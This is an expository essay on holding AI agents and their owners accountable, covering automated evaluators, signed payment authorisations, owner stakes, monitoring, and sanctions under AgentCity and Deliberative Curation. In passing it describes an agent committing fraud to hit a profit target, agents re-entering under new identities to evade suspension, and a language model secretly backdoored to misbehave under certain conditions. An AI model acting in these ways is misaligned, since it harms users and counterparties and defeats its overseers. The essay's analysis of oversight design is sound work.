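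A program can do the evaluator's job if the task has one correct answer. *SoK: Decentralized Agent Economic Infrastructure* (2026) describes a test of ERC-8183 on a local copy of Ethereum's software, in which agents had to calculate the cryptographic fingerprints of documents. An ordinary evaluator in this system can approve a wrong answer, reject a right one or say nothing. In the alternative design, a program recalculates the fingerprint before it accepts or rejects the work, and in one version the agent can start this check itself. This kind of check wouldn't work for a task without a single correct answer, such as designing a good logo.

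Signed payment authorisations, such as those in Google's payment protocol AP2, address a different dispute, over whether the buyer approved the purchase. The user signs with a cryptographic key, and how much the signature proves depends on what the authorisation covers. A signature on an exact list of goods and their price is strong evidence that whoever held the key approved that purchase.

If the user signed an instruction in advance, such as to buy running shoes for up to $100, the signature proves only the limits. If the agent then buys a $95 pair in a child's size, the purchase is within the price limit, but the signature cannot show whether the user would have wanted those shoes, whether a misleading web page influenced the agent's choice, or whether the shoes arrived. For delivery, AP2 also supports escrow that holds the money until buyer and seller both confirm the transaction.

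### Who should bear the sanction

A signed authorisation can link an agent to a person or company, which matters because the agent itself may have nothing to lose. In *Governing AI Agents*, Noam Kolt expects ordinary monitoring and enforcement to be difficult when agents act at great speed and scale and make decisions nobody can interpret. Kolt also sees dangers in giving agents something to lose.

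In one of Kolt's examples, a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform within a few months. The instruction doesn't specify which methods the agent may use, when it should ask for permission or whether it may delegate work to other agents. If the agent resorts to fraud, losing its account would be no punishment to it, but the user would care about losing the $100,000.

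*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes an economy in which every agent has a registered human owner, and any tool or further agent that it creates inherits the same owner. Software monitors agents for unusual behaviour and can freeze one immediately. A panel of at least five people then examines the evidence and can take the owner's stake, lower the agent's reputation or freeze all the owner's agents. Replacing an agent no longer provides a clean start, because the new agent has the same owner.

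The stake has to be large enough that an owner can expect to lose more than they gain by cheating. If the system detects half of all violations and takes half the stake each time it detects one, an owner who could gain $100 by cheating has to deposit more than $400. Ruan and Zhang acknowledge that an owner who is willing to lose the money can keep misbehaving until the system detects it. Their planned experiment does not test dishonest owners. The scheme also depends on correct registration, and a dishonest owner might pay other people to register agents on the owner's behalf.

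*Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) relies less on deterrence. Its protocol is for AI agents that maintain a shared knowledge base. Many such agents have no memory from one session to the next, so an agent may not know that it was sanctioned yesterday. The system therefore enforces sanctions itself, first by limiting how much an agent can contribute and then by suspending its privileges. These restrictions may deter an attentive operator, the person or company that runs the agent. If they don't, they still contain the damage, even from an agent as indifferent to sanctions as Anchor in the simulated town.

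Containment also allows a gentler response to faults. If an agent's errors look random, Johnson's protocol treats them as a malfunction and quarantines the agent, so its votes count for less and its contributions wait longer for review. Errors that consistently favour one side suggest an attack. If nobody repairs a faulty agent in time, it faces the usual sanctions. Johnson's simulation did not test any of these sanctions, so how well they work is unknown.

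Suspending an agent contains it only if it cannot return under another name. Johnson's protocol gives newcomers the minimum voting weight, bars them from reviewing others' work and subjects their own work to extra scrutiny. These restrictions are a form of the dues Friedman and Resnick describe, and they apply to honest newcomers too.

### Owners who cannot foresee what their agents do

Punishing owners for acts they neither ordered nor expected may seem unfair, and perhaps pointless. Ruan and Zhang themselves point out that owners cannot observe their agents' reasoning and that closely monitoring many agents is too expensive. An owner who could not have prevented a violation has nothing to learn from the penalty.

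Owners still control a great deal, even if they cannot predict an agent's individual acts. They decide whether to use the agent at all, how much it may spend and which actions need approval. Johnson's protocol notifies the operator when sanctions escalate, so the operator can pause the agent and fix the problem. He adds that, under rules such as the EU's AI Act, whoever deploys an AI system is responsible for its behaviour, however autonomous it is.

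Suppose an agent earns its owner $15 per job but causes $1,000 of harm in 2% of jobs, or $20 per job on average. An owner who has to pay for the harm loses $5 per job and will stop using the agent or make it safer. If checking each job costs $5 and prevents three quarters of the harm, the owner makes $5 per job. To decide, the owner only needs to know how often jobs cause harm, which a reliable record of past jobs can show. An owner who does not have to pay for the harm will skip the checks and keep the $15.

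This argument is weaker for rare disasters. A record of a thousand safe jobs provides little evidence about a failure that happens once in a million jobs, and an owner with $10,000 cannot pay for $10 million of damage. Requiring a stake or insurance would guarantee that some money is available, but it would also burden careful owners.

A model's developer is sometimes in a better position to prevent harm than the owners of the agents that run on it. Ruan and Zhang consider a language model secretly altered to misbehave under certain conditions, which could affect all of those agents at once. Each owner might see only one strange failure, while the developer could compare them all and correct the cause. Penalizing only the owners would give the developer little reason to do so, unless owners could recover their losses from the developer or switch to another model.
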